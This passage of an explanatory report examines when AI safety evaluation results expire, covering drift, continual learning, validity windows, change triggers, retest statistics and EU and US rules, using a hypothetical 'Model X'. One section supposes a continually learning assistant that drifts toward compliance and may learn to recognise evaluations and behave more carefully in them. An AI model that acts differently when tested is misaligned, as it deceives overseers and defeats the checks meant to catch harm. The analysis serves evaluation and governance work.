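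The method detects even tiny changes, so evaluators can't tell from an alarm alone whether a change matters for safety. The method can also miss a change that matters a great deal. A new filter on the same weights, like the one on Fable 5, doesn't alter the probabilities for a harmless prompt, because the prompt doesn't trigger the filter. An evaluator of Model X could track probabilities as a cheap daily check on the weights, where the API allows it, and rerun some of the harmful requests less often to check the filters.

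Such monitoring may breach a provider's terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language broad enough to discourage it. Cohere, which scored the highest percentage of the points available to it, explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

### Systems that learn or remember

All these methods compare a model with an earlier, fixed version of itself. That makes sense as long as developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen without the freezing step. In *continual learning*, a model's weights keep changing as people use it, so the model they use is never exactly the one that evaluators tested.

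The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gradually gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have honest reasons for asking. The assistant learns that complying tends to satisfy people, so it refuses less often. After six months, its capability and refusal test results are both out of date, although nobody has attacked it or decided to update it. It might also learn to recognise evaluations by their style and behave more carefully in them than elsewhere.

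Drift of this kind is hard to detect from one month to the next. If Model X's failure rate rose by 0.4 points a month, a run of 1,000 requests would hardly ever differ significantly from the previous month's run. After six months the rate would be 4.4%, more than double the original. The evaluator would have a good chance of detecting the rise by comparing each run with the one from March, but very little chance by comparing it with the previous month's.

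When a chatbot recalls a user's name from memory or reads an uploaded file, it looks up the information and its weights stay the same. If a stored document causes harm, the developer can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from the weights. But even when the snapshot and the day are the same, a user who has spent months telling Model X about a job in computer security may get answers that a new user would not. A test with an empty memory therefore covers only new users. To cover other users, the evaluator has to write sample memories, load them before each test and publish them with the result.

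The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible responses to models whose weights change during use. Developers could keep the model within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, log what it learns, or separate the parts that hold its safety training from the parts that learn. Researchers could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but current methods for finding these mechanisms assume that the model doesn't change. None of these ideas is fully developed. As of January 2026, continual learning was not yet used at scale in the most advanced models. If developers re-tested a model constantly, it would learn from the test questions and might learn to pass the test without becoming any safer.

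## How to decide that a result has expired

An evaluator who knows that a model can change without notice still has to decide when to stop presenting a figure as current. Researchers have written little about this question. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) grouped 262 papers on validating AI agents according to each paper's main concern. Of these, 105 were about how agents behave and only 14 were about temporal validity, which covers how agents drift as their memory, software and surroundings change. The existing proposals are mostly arguments, and few of their numbers were measured.

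### A date set in advance

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose that evaluators give every result a *validity window*, a period after which someone has to repeat the evaluation. The window's length depends on the kind of evidence. They also give each kind a ceiling, the highest reliability (out of 1) that anyone should assign to it.

| Evidence | Ceiling | Suggested window |
|---|---|---|
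| Language model as grader, or crowd workers | 0.70 | Weeks |
| Structured rubric or automatic metric | 0.85 | None given |
| Controlled human evaluation | 0.95 | Months |
| Mathematical proof | 1.00 | Indefinite |

A language model graded the Model X test, so the 2% result would expire within weeks. Its reliability would then fall to a minimum, which Gilda and Gilda describe as "uncertain, not disproved".

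The main advantage of a validity window is that it works even if nobody notices a change. If the evaluator closes down in May, readers can still see in September that the expiry date has passed.

A window takes no account of what happens to the model. If the developer replaces its filter two days after the test, even a few weeks is too long. For open weights on the evaluator's own machine, a few weeks may be far too short. Treating the window as a maximum would let the evaluator declare the first result expired sooner, but the evaluator would still have to repeat the second test for no good reason.

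Gilda and Gilda also consider the objection that teams might rerun a test just to make its result look current. They reply that rerunning a weak test doesn't raise the limit on how strongly its result can support a claim. This is true, but it doesn't help a reader when the test has leaked into the training data, because the new date is still misleading.

None of the windows is based on data, and Gilda and Gilda leave measuring decay to future work. They cite research that puts the useful life of static public tests at six to twelve months, after which too many of the questions appear in training data. That research is not evidence about how fast models change.

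### Expiry on named events

Facchini would tie new audits to model changes instead of a fixed interval. The triggers would include a deprecation notice, the announcement of a redirect, or a change in the fingerprint that some providers return to identify their server configuration. Under a six-month window, an August 2026 result for `gemini-3.7-flash` would have remained current until February, even though Google was redirecting calls to that name to a different model by 8 October.

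The new audit may have to measure more than the old one did. Facchini cites a study of ride-hailing platforms that had changed what drivers could see about a request. The study no longer found the discrimination that earlier research had documented at the request stage, but it did find discrimination in cancellations after drivers had accepted. An auditor who repeated only the original measurement would have reported that the discrimination was gone.

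Abraham and Bucknall distinguish three types of trigger and attach a different duty to each:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark suite, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Fully re-evaluate the model |
| Drift | A measurable change in responses to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
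| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a set period |

Replacing Model X's filter would set off the component trigger at once, but it would set off the capability trigger only if the developer then found that refusals had changed significantly. A provider always knows when it has changed a component, but it has to keep running tests to know whether the other two triggers have been set off.

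Abraham and Bucknall do not settle how large a shift must be to count. They also warn that providers may tune their models to the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifts. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, but admit that this would only reduce the problem. Rotation also requires more bridge runs, because each new set of prompts is a new version of the tool.

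The strongest evidence against relying on events comes from Facchini's own audit, in which GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed over a year without any documented event to explain it. Facchini proposes requiring providers to announce changes and identify the model version in every reply. Until they do, an evaluator who waits for events will miss unannounced changes.

### Reviewing claims one at a time

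Iacono proposes no general expiry date for results. A reviewer should ask which part of the conclusion depends on the tested system being similar to the current one, rather than how much to discount an old result. Rerunning a whole study after every release would be expensive and often unnecessary, so the effort should depend on how sensitive the claim is to change, what is at stake and how broadly the claim is meant to apply.

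Iacono suggests the least that authors should do for each type of claim. For a current ranking, they should state the date in the sentence and, if the conclusion might have changed, test a newer model. For the behaviour of a deployed system, they should record the full configuration and name the changes that would require them to check the result again. For an error pattern, they should retest some typical failures. For an effect on people, they should ask whether the explanation depends on what the model could do.

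Figures that Iacono collected from OpenAI suggest judging each claim about an older model separately, rather than discounting them all by the same amount. The update from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 raised the score on OSWorld 2.0 by 15.1 points, but the score on Agents' Last Exam by only 5.8. These comparisons mix changes in the model with changes in prompts and tools, so they don't measure the effect of age.

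Retesting only typical failures can make it look as if the developer has fixed a problem when nothing has changed. Suppose an evaluator resends only the 20 requests that Model X answered harmfully. If every request has the same 2% chance of a harmful reply, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that an unchanged model answers all 20 without harm. The evaluator can use such a retest to check whether particular failures are repeatable, but not to update the 2%.

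The weakness of Iacono's approach is that it sets no deadline for the review. In Iacono's own audit, only three of 40 records clearly included updated evidence. An evaluator can fix this by adding a review date, which requires someone to recheck the claim without treating it as expired.

### Continuous measurement

Facchini describes a 2022 proposal by Minkkinen and colleagues for *continuous auditing*, in which an organisation checks its own AI system in near real time. This can catch unannounced changes, which is why Facchini also recommends regular checks. But a customer who finds a change in a provider's model can't reverse it, so continuous auditing works best for organisations that control their own systems.

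A cheap version for Model X would be to resend 200 of the requests every month and raise an alarm if at least nine replies are harmful. If the true rate stays at 2%, about 2% of months will produce a false alarm, so about one year in five will include one. If the rate rises to 6%, the chance of an alarm in the first month is 85%. If it rises only to 3%, the chance is 15%. Small monthly samples are therefore good for finding large changes quickly, but a month without an alarm is only weak evidence that there hasn't been a small change.

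Monitoring software can also fail. Gilda and Gilda built a test harness that recorded every failed script as a success because of a mismatch between two programs. Their ordinary tests missed the fault, and they found it only by searching the database. A similar fault could make the Model X monitor report zero harmful replies every month. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore calls for independent testing of the monitors. For Model X, this could mean giving the grader some replies known to be harmful.

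Srivastava argues that evidence has "a validity period, not a refresh rate". On this view, continuous assurance combines monitoring with scheduled reviews, deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and reassessment after changes. Srivastava would reserve the most intensive monitoring for systems where a failure would have serious consequences and either the safeguards are unproven, the evidence is stale, or harm might spread before anyone noticed. A chatbot that recommends films would need much less.

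### Auditing a whole class of models

Facchini's other remedy is to test a property across a provider's successive models. This works for properties the models share, such as the preference for founders from elite universities, but not for a flaw found in only one model or a failure rate that depends heavily on one product's filters.

Even for a suitable property, a class-level audit gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect in a given model. Facchini's pooled elite premium was 0.49 standard deviations, but the averages for individual models ranged from 0.17 to 0.72. The next model could fall outside that range or even lack the premium, so an evaluator should still run a short check on each new release.

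### A formula for decay

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, put the ageing of evidence into a formula. They start from a decision D, such as deploying a model, and the evidence E for it. Conf(D | E) is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how well the evidence supports the decision. An organisation should act only if this number exceeds a threshold τ, which it sets in advance according to what is at stake. If nobody renews the evidence, confidence falls roughly as

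Conf(t) = Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀))

where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, t₀, and λ is the rate of decay. The decision loses its support when confidence reaches τ. Solving for that moment gives a lifetime of

t − t₀ = ln(Conf₀/τ) / λ

If Conf₀ is 0.95 and λ is 0.05 per month (both invented values), a result can support a decision with a threshold of 0.8 for about 3.4 months, and a less serious decision with a threshold of 0.6 for about 9.2 months. A single expiry date is therefore not enough, because the same result can be too old for a hospital but still recent enough for a hobbyist.

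Srivastava and Sah call the exponential curve illustrative and say that real decay is often sudden. In their formula confidence also falls to zero, whereas they write that it falls to whatever level is justified without any evidence. They want organisations to time new tests by a measured rate of decay, but they don't supply one, and an evaluator who guesses the rate, λ, is in effect choosing a validity window.

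An evaluator could make λ measurable by treating it as the frequency of changes that matter. If such changes happen at random at a constant rate, e^(−λt) is the probability that none has happened after time t. With three changes a year, the probability of no change after four months is 37%. The evaluator could estimate the frequency from changelogs, but would miss changes the provider didn't disclose.

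### A register of what each result depends on

Srivastava's framework replaces gradual decay with an Evidence Validity Register. Each entry names the claim, the test behind it, the exact configuration, the conditions and date of the test, the uncertainty and the person responsible. It also has a *review-by date* and may have a *hard expiry*, which cannot come before the review-by date. The entry lists the components that the evidence depends on and marks each as critical, relevant or peripheral.

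When a component changes, the evaluator classifies the change as a patch, minor or major and looks up its effect:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

The four impacts have specific meanings:

- *No effect*: the evaluator only records the change.
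- *Review*: a person confirms that the evidence still holds.
- *Retest*: nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone has repeated the test, but it can support an existing approval until a stated deadline.
- *Invalid*: the evidence no longer supports the claim, which goes back to being unresolved.

For the Model X result, the filters would be a critical dependency and the server hardware perhaps a relevant one. If the filter were completely replaced, the 2% figure would no longer be valid for the current system, but a server patch would not affect it.

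If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, so evaluators gain nothing by leaving the list blank. If an approval relies on several pieces of evidence, it expires no later than the earliest hard expiry date among them. When any of that evidence becomes invalid or needs a retest, whoever gave the approval must review it.

Srivastava describes the table as a set of illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. The distinction between a patch and a major change is hard to apply from outside, because evaluators often have only the provider's description. The table also treats each change separately, so a model's failure rate could rise by 0.4 points a month without any single change counting as more than a patch. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and recommends a limit on cumulative change.

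### Which inferences an update reopens

The register treats each piece of evidence as a whole, but one result can support several inferences. Reynolds describes each step of an argument by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For Model X, one step might extend the result from the 1,000 requests to similar requests in March, another from the API to the chat app, and a third from March to September.

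If each step has its own evidence, an update should require rechecking only the steps whose descriptions it changes. For example, a new system prompt in the chat app requires rechecking the step from the API to the app, but not the step from 1,000 requests to similar requests through the API. For the step from March to September, Reynolds would require either evidence from the later period or a condition for retesting that was declared in advance.

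But changing one component can affect what we can infer about another that stayed the same. Suppose a separate study found that a customer's filter catches 90% of Model X's harmful replies. If Model X replies harmfully to 2% of requests, 0.2% of requests lead to a harmful reply that reaches a user. The developer then updates the model, and the 2% rate falls to 1%. Combining the new rate with the old filter study gives a prediction of 0.1%. But if the remaining harmful replies are subtler and the filter catches only half of them, the true figure is 0.5%, more than twice what it was before the update.

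Reynolds gives a similar example with lawyers who review a model's drafts. The average share of errors they catch may not apply to the best models, whose errors are harder to spot. When listing what a result depends on, an evaluator should therefore include any component whose output the tested component handles, such as the model in the filter study.

### How to tell whether a change matters

All these approaches lead sooner or later to a retest, and the evaluator then has to decide whether the old figure still holds. Suppose the evaluator resends 200 of the requests to Model X, using version 1.2 of the test, and six replies are harmful. The rate is 3%, one point above the original 2%. The standard error of the difference is

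√(0.03 × 0.97/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.0128, or 1.28 points

and the 90% interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 1.28 points, or about −1.1 to 3.1.

The interval includes zero, so the evaluator has not shown that the rate changed. The data are also compatible with a rise of three points, so they don't show that the rate is stable either. A smaller sample makes a finding of "no significant change" more likely, and an evaluator who wanted to keep using an old figure could exploit this by running a tiny retest.

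*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a tolerance, the largest change that wouldn't matter, and then has to show that the true change is smaller. With a tolerance of 2 points, one test has to rule out a rise of 2 points or more, and another a fall of 2 points or more. If each test uses a 5% significance level, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. The small retest's interval, −1.1 to 3.1, includes 0 but extends above 2, so the retest has shown neither change nor stability.

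Suppose the evaluator instead sends every request twice and gets 60 harmful replies out of 2,000. The rate is again 3%, but the interval is now 0.04 to 1.96 points. It excludes zero and lies within the tolerance, so the rate has apparently changed, but not by enough to matter. Both conclusions are marginal, because a 95% interval would include zero and extend past 2 points. The calculation also treats replies to repeated requests as independent.

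Larger changes can produce other combinations:

| Retest | 90% interval for the change, in points | Conclusion with a tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in 2,000 | −0.9 to 0.9 | No sign of change, and any change is too small to matter |
| 60 in 2,000 | 0.04 to 1.96 | A change too small to matter |
| 6 in 200 | −1.1 to 3.1 | Undecided |
| 50 in 1,000 | 1.7 to 4.3 | A change that may or may not matter |
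| 60 in 1,000 | 2.6 to 5.4 | A change that matters |

The evaluator can calculate the necessary sample size before retesting. If the rate is still 2%, a retest of about 720 requests has an 80% chance of showing that any change is under 2 percentage points. Even unlimited new data would give only a 46% chance of showing that the change is under 1 point, because the original run of 1,000 requests is too imprecise.

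### Letting the stakes set the tolerance

A tolerance of 2 points may sound strict, but it would allow Model X's failure rate to double from 2% to 4%. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the harmful replies can lead to. Srivastava divides the expected loss from a request into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

A company can turn this into a tolerance. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests of this kind a month, and one in ten harmful replies leads to real harm. A 2-point rise would then mean 200 more harmful replies and 20 more cases of harm each month. If the company could accept at most five more cases a month, its tolerance should be 0.5 points. The original run is much too small to detect a change that size, so the company would need a new, larger baseline.

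The tolerance can be different for a rise in the rate than for a fall. A company that only wants to avoid extra harm can test for a rise and ignore a fall, while a journalist who wants to quote the rate accurately cares about both. In either case, the evaluator must choose the tolerance before seeing the retest, because afterwards they could choose one that lets almost any result pass.

When failures could be catastrophic, it may be more useful to ask whether the current failure rate is below a fixed limit than whether it has changed since March. Srivastava counts a claim about a rate as supported only if the upper confidence bound on the rate is at or below a limit chosen before the test. With no failures, it takes 29 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Model X failed 60 of 2,000 trials, which gives a one-sided upper bound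 of about 3.7%, so it would pass a limit of 4% but not one of 3%.

### Banks and company auditors

Other fields have managed ageing evidence for much longer. Banks use statistical models for tasks such as judging which borrowers are likely to repay. According to Srivastava, supervisors' guidance requires banks to validate a model before use, monitor it, compare its results with actual outcomes and document decisions about changes. In effect, this combines continuous measurement with reviews after named events.

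The comparison with banks fails where somebody else controls the model. A bank that runs its own model knows when the model changes, but an evaluator of Model X may not. Banks also eventually learn which borrowers repaid, whereas an evaluator rarely learns what users did with a harmful reply. Srivastava notes that interagency guidance issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

Srivastava and Sah admire financial auditing for separating roles, so that one group produces the evidence, another verifies it and a third decides how much is enough. Under the same separation, an AI developer with a favorable test result couldn't decide alone how long it stays valid. Audited accounts also cover a closed period. The accounts for 2025 don't become false in 2026, because readers understand that they describe the company's finances in 2025 and not its current ones.

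But companies usually publish new accounts every year, and auditors can inspect their books. Nobody has to repeat the Model X test, and an outside evaluator can't inspect the developer's filters. An annual cycle works for accounts partly because auditors have this access, and it would offer much less protection for a model that can change overnight.

### A procedure for evaluators

The following procedure is a synthesis of these proposals. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

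1. Before the first run, set the tolerance according to what readers will use the result for. Make the run large enough to detect a change of that size later.
2. When publishing, list each claim separately with the components it depends on, the events that would trigger a review, a review date and an expiry date.
3. When a trigger occurs or the review date arrives, check whether the result was wrong from the start. If it was, withdraw it.
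4. Otherwise, mark every claim that the change could affect as stale, including claims about components that have to deal with the changed component's output. Leave the others alone.
5. Retest the stale claims on the current system with the same version of the tool and a sample size chosen in advance. Compare the result with the original run and not just the latest one, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.
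6. If the interval lies within the tolerance, renew the claim with the new figure and date. If it lies wholly outside, publish the new figure and warn people who relied on the old one. If it is undecided, collect a larger sample.
7. If nobody has settled the question by the expiry date, declare the claim expired.

For Model X, the evaluator chooses a tolerance of 2 points, a review date of 10 June and an expiry date of 10 September. The triggers are any announced change to the weights, filters or routing, and nine or more harmful replies in a monthly sample of 200. The evaluator publishes two claims. The first is that the snapshot gave harmful replies to 20 of 1,000 requests on 10 March. The second is that customers using it through the API get harmful replies to about 2% of such requests.

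On 20 April the developer announces that it has switched to a cheaper output filter. The evaluator finds no mistake in the March run, so it withdraws nothing. The first claim describes a past event and still stands, but the second is now stale. The April sample contains six harmful replies, which is too few to set off the alarm, but the sample also has too few requests to show stability. The evaluator therefore sends all 1,000 requests twice and gets 60 harmful replies.

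The interval of 0.04 to 1.96 points lies within the 2-point tolerance, so the evaluator renews the second claim with a rate of 3%, dates it to April and marks the 2% figure from March as superseded. Customers who chose Model X because of the old figure have no reason to reconsider, if 2 points was the right tolerance for them. The evaluator keeps comparing new rates with the original March figure because a later rate of 4.5% would be only 1.5 points above the April figure but 2.5 points above the March one, which exceeds the tolerance.

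If the developer had retired the snapshot in May, before the retest, the evaluator could have declared the second claim expired immediately, because no customer could still use the system it described. The first claim would have remained true. A test of Model Y would have produced a new result with its own baseline and expiry date rather than renewing the old one.

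## What laws and company safety policies require after a change

Developers and evaluators have to run the retest in this procedure only if a law, a code or a published company policy requires it. Two cases about Model X show how much the existing rules require.

In the *filter change*, the developer keeps the same weights but switches to a cheaper output filter and rewrites the system prompt. In the *better test*, the developer changes nothing, but version 2.0 of the evaluator's test finds harmful replies to 6% of the requests, compared with 2% for version 1.2. In each case, the developer might have to retest the model, update a report, or tell somebody, or might not have to do anything.

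### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of computing work).

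If Model X is below that line, the provider probably has to do very little about the filter change. It must keep the documentation up to date, but the Commission's list of what the documentation must contain covers topics such as architecture, training data and energy use, and doesn't mention filters or system prompts. The better test wouldn't require the provider to do anything about the model's safety.

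If Model X is above the line, its provider must assess the risks "continuously". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle. A new filter therefore leaves the existing duties in place rather than creating a new model with its own duties. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before "key decisions". They don't specify the length of the interval or whether replacing a filter is a key decision. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

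### When a developer must update its Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more precise rules, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary. A provider can sign it to help show that it complies with the Act, though signing isn't conclusive proof. Providers who don't sign must show in another way that they comply. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code.

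Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update it on "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the report itself named in advance has come about.
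- The model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) or affordances (such as access to tools) have changed materially, or will.
- People use the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

Whether the filter change meets this test depends on the report's justification. If the justification was that Model X lacks the knowledge to help anyone build a weapon, switching to a cheaper filter hardly affects it. But the switch could undermine the whole case if the report relied on the filter to stop Model X from giving out dangerous information. A stricter filter, like the one Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5, would normally strengthen such a case. The more likely reason for an update would then be that someone had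 found a way around the old safeguards.

A provider can decide much of this in advance, because the Code requires each report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Suppose the report on Model X lists a harmful-reply rate above 2.5% as one such condition. If the new filter raises the rate to 3%, the provider must update the report. If the threshold were 5% instead, a rise to 3% would not meet that condition.

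The developer can't know the new rate without testing the filter. The Code requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The Code's examples include elapsed time, training compute and user access, but not a change of filter. A developer could therefore choose trigger points that wouldn't prompt a test in this case, though it would still have a general duty to assess risks continuously.

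### Deadlines and who finds out

When a deliberate change triggers an update, the signatory must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. For the filter change, it might be able to reuse tests of what the weights can do, but not tests of the safeguards.

The AI Office may hear about the change later than customers do. A signatory must send an updated report within five business days of confirming the report internally. If the developer confirms the report on Friday 17 April and releases the filter on Monday 20 April, it has until Friday 24 April to send the report to the AI Office. The Code also allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

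Signatories have to publish a summary of the report, and of any updates, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A signatory could therefore follow the Code exactly and still leave the outside evaluator of Model X unaware that the March result is out of date.

Another gap is that a new system prompt doesn't by itself require a new Model Report, even though the report must include the system prompt. If the change doesn't materially undermine the justification, the AI Office's copy may still contain the old prompt. Signatories do have to keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations up to date in case the AI Office requests it, so even a trivial filter change should appear in the developer's own files.

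A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The first exemption doesn't mention filters. A developer might claim it after the filter change because the weights are the same. The AI Office might reply that the new system prompt has changed the model's propensities.

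The Code separately requires the company to reassess its whole safety framework every 12 months. The company must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been or will be materially undermined, for example because safeguards have become "materially less effective". This explicitly covers a weaker filter, although the reassessment concerns the company's procedures rather than the score of one model.

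### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes the full conditions for the last exemption. The provider first needs a *safe reference model*, which either came onto the market before the chapter was published or has been through the full risk assessment. The provider must also know that model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

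A second model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities.
3. No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

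The provider of such a model doesn't have to make the six-month update, hire external evaluators, or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still update the report if something materially undermines the justification.

These conditions can apply to two versions of one model, because the chapter's glossary treats a model with different safeguards as a different version and compares models version by version. Suppose the developer of Model X uses the version with the old filter as its reference. The version with the new filter should easily meet the benchmark condition, because the weights are the same and the benchmarks measure capability. The exemption then depends mainly on whether the developer knows that the safeguards differ in a way that matters.

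A developer that hasn't measured the new filter may not know of any such difference. The chapter limits this problem by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement error, but it gives no figure. An independent test of the new filter would be the obvious way to find the difference, but the exemption removes the duty to commission one.

If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped. A discovery about an old model can therefore reopen the assessment of a newer one, even if the newer model has not changed.

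### When only the test has improved

The Code deals with the better test more directly than with the filter change. Its examples of grounds for an update include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" and developments that materially undermine a test's external validity (how well its results represent behaviour outside the test).

The Code also requires signatories to test as hard as the relevant attackers would. If attackers already present their requests as fiction, the plain wording of version 1.2 fell short of this standard. The 6% from version 2.0 is then better evidence of the risk, even if the developer of Model X objects that the added fictional scenes make it measure something else. If the report's justification relied on the 2%, the developer should update it.

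The Code gives the developer "a reasonable amount of time" to do so but doesn't specify a number of days. The six-month rule doesn't set a deadline either, because it exempts unchanged models. The time starts when the developer becomes aware of the grounds, so an outside evaluator who finds the 6% would do well to tell the developer directly and keep a dated copy of the message. The Code binds only its signatories and doesn't require the evaluator to report anything.

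### When another company modifies the model

Different rules apply if a customer modifies Model X. As Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, the customer becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fallback thresholds apply if the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure.

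Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this threshold applies only to such downstream companies, not to the original provider. Under the guidelines, Model X remains the same model however much further its developer trains it.

A compute threshold is easy to check, but it can't detect the changes that matter most for a harmful-request test. Replacing a filter or a system prompt involves no further training of the model at all. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals may need very little. Suppose Model X has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a customer fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, this takes

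6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the customer has used roughly two millionths of it. The modified model might fulfil nearly every harmful request, which would surely be a significant change in risk, but the customer would still be far below the threshold. The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. Even a modifier above the threshold has to document only the modification.

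### High-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act also regulates AI systems by their use, with stricter rules for "high-risk" purposes such as recruitment and law enforcement. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became applicable on 27 July 2026, postponed these stricter rules to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

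A system in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. If a company builds a recruitment tool on Model X in 2026, adding a filter in 2028 might or might not count as a significant design change. The rule gives companies a reason to avoid changing old systems, or to describe their changes as minor. It is also unclear whether the Omnibus postpones the dates for public authorities.

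### California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), so the public may get it at the same time as the model. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

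Whether a filter change requires a report under SB 53 depends on whether a model with the same weights and a different filter counts as "substantially modified". The phrase contains no threshold for compute, capability or behaviour. Instead, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to ZwillGen) set their own criteria for when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, and must explain them in a published safety framework.

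Under SB 53, the better test doesn't trigger a transparency report, because the developer hasn't deployed anything new. It might lead a large developer to revise its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). The law also doesn't require annual third-party audits, so a developer's judgement that a change was too small to report may go unchecked.

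A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data before releasing a system or a "substantial modification" to one, according to CalMatters' copy of the official summary of SB 53. Even if the filter change counted as a substantial modification, the documentation would describe the data and wouldn't show how often the system now gives harmful replies.

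### New York and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. A new audit is due each year whether or not the tool has changed, so if the company that makes the tool changes its filter the day after an audit, the employer can still rely on that audit for the rest of the year.

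The one-year audit limit is a legal version of Gilda and Gilda's validity window and has the same weakness. Facchini's GPT-4.1 results suggest that bias can shift within a year. The limit also doesn't get shorter when a better audit method becomes available. But the rule is easy to enforce, because an inspector needs only the audit date and doesn't have to decide whether a change was material.

New York State's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't yet require anything after a filter change. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. With annual audits, a change could go unexamined by outsiders for about a year at most.

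### What companies have promised

Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve addressed how often to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

Most of these policies depend on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The three best-known policies have different implications for the two cases:

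- **Anthropic.** Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy used capability thresholds to decide when Anthropic had to upgrade its protections. A new filter doesn't change what the weights can do, so it wouldn't cross a threshold, while a better test might show that the model had already crossed one. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite organised around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. METR's description of the old policy is therefore no longer a guide to Anthropic's current commitments.
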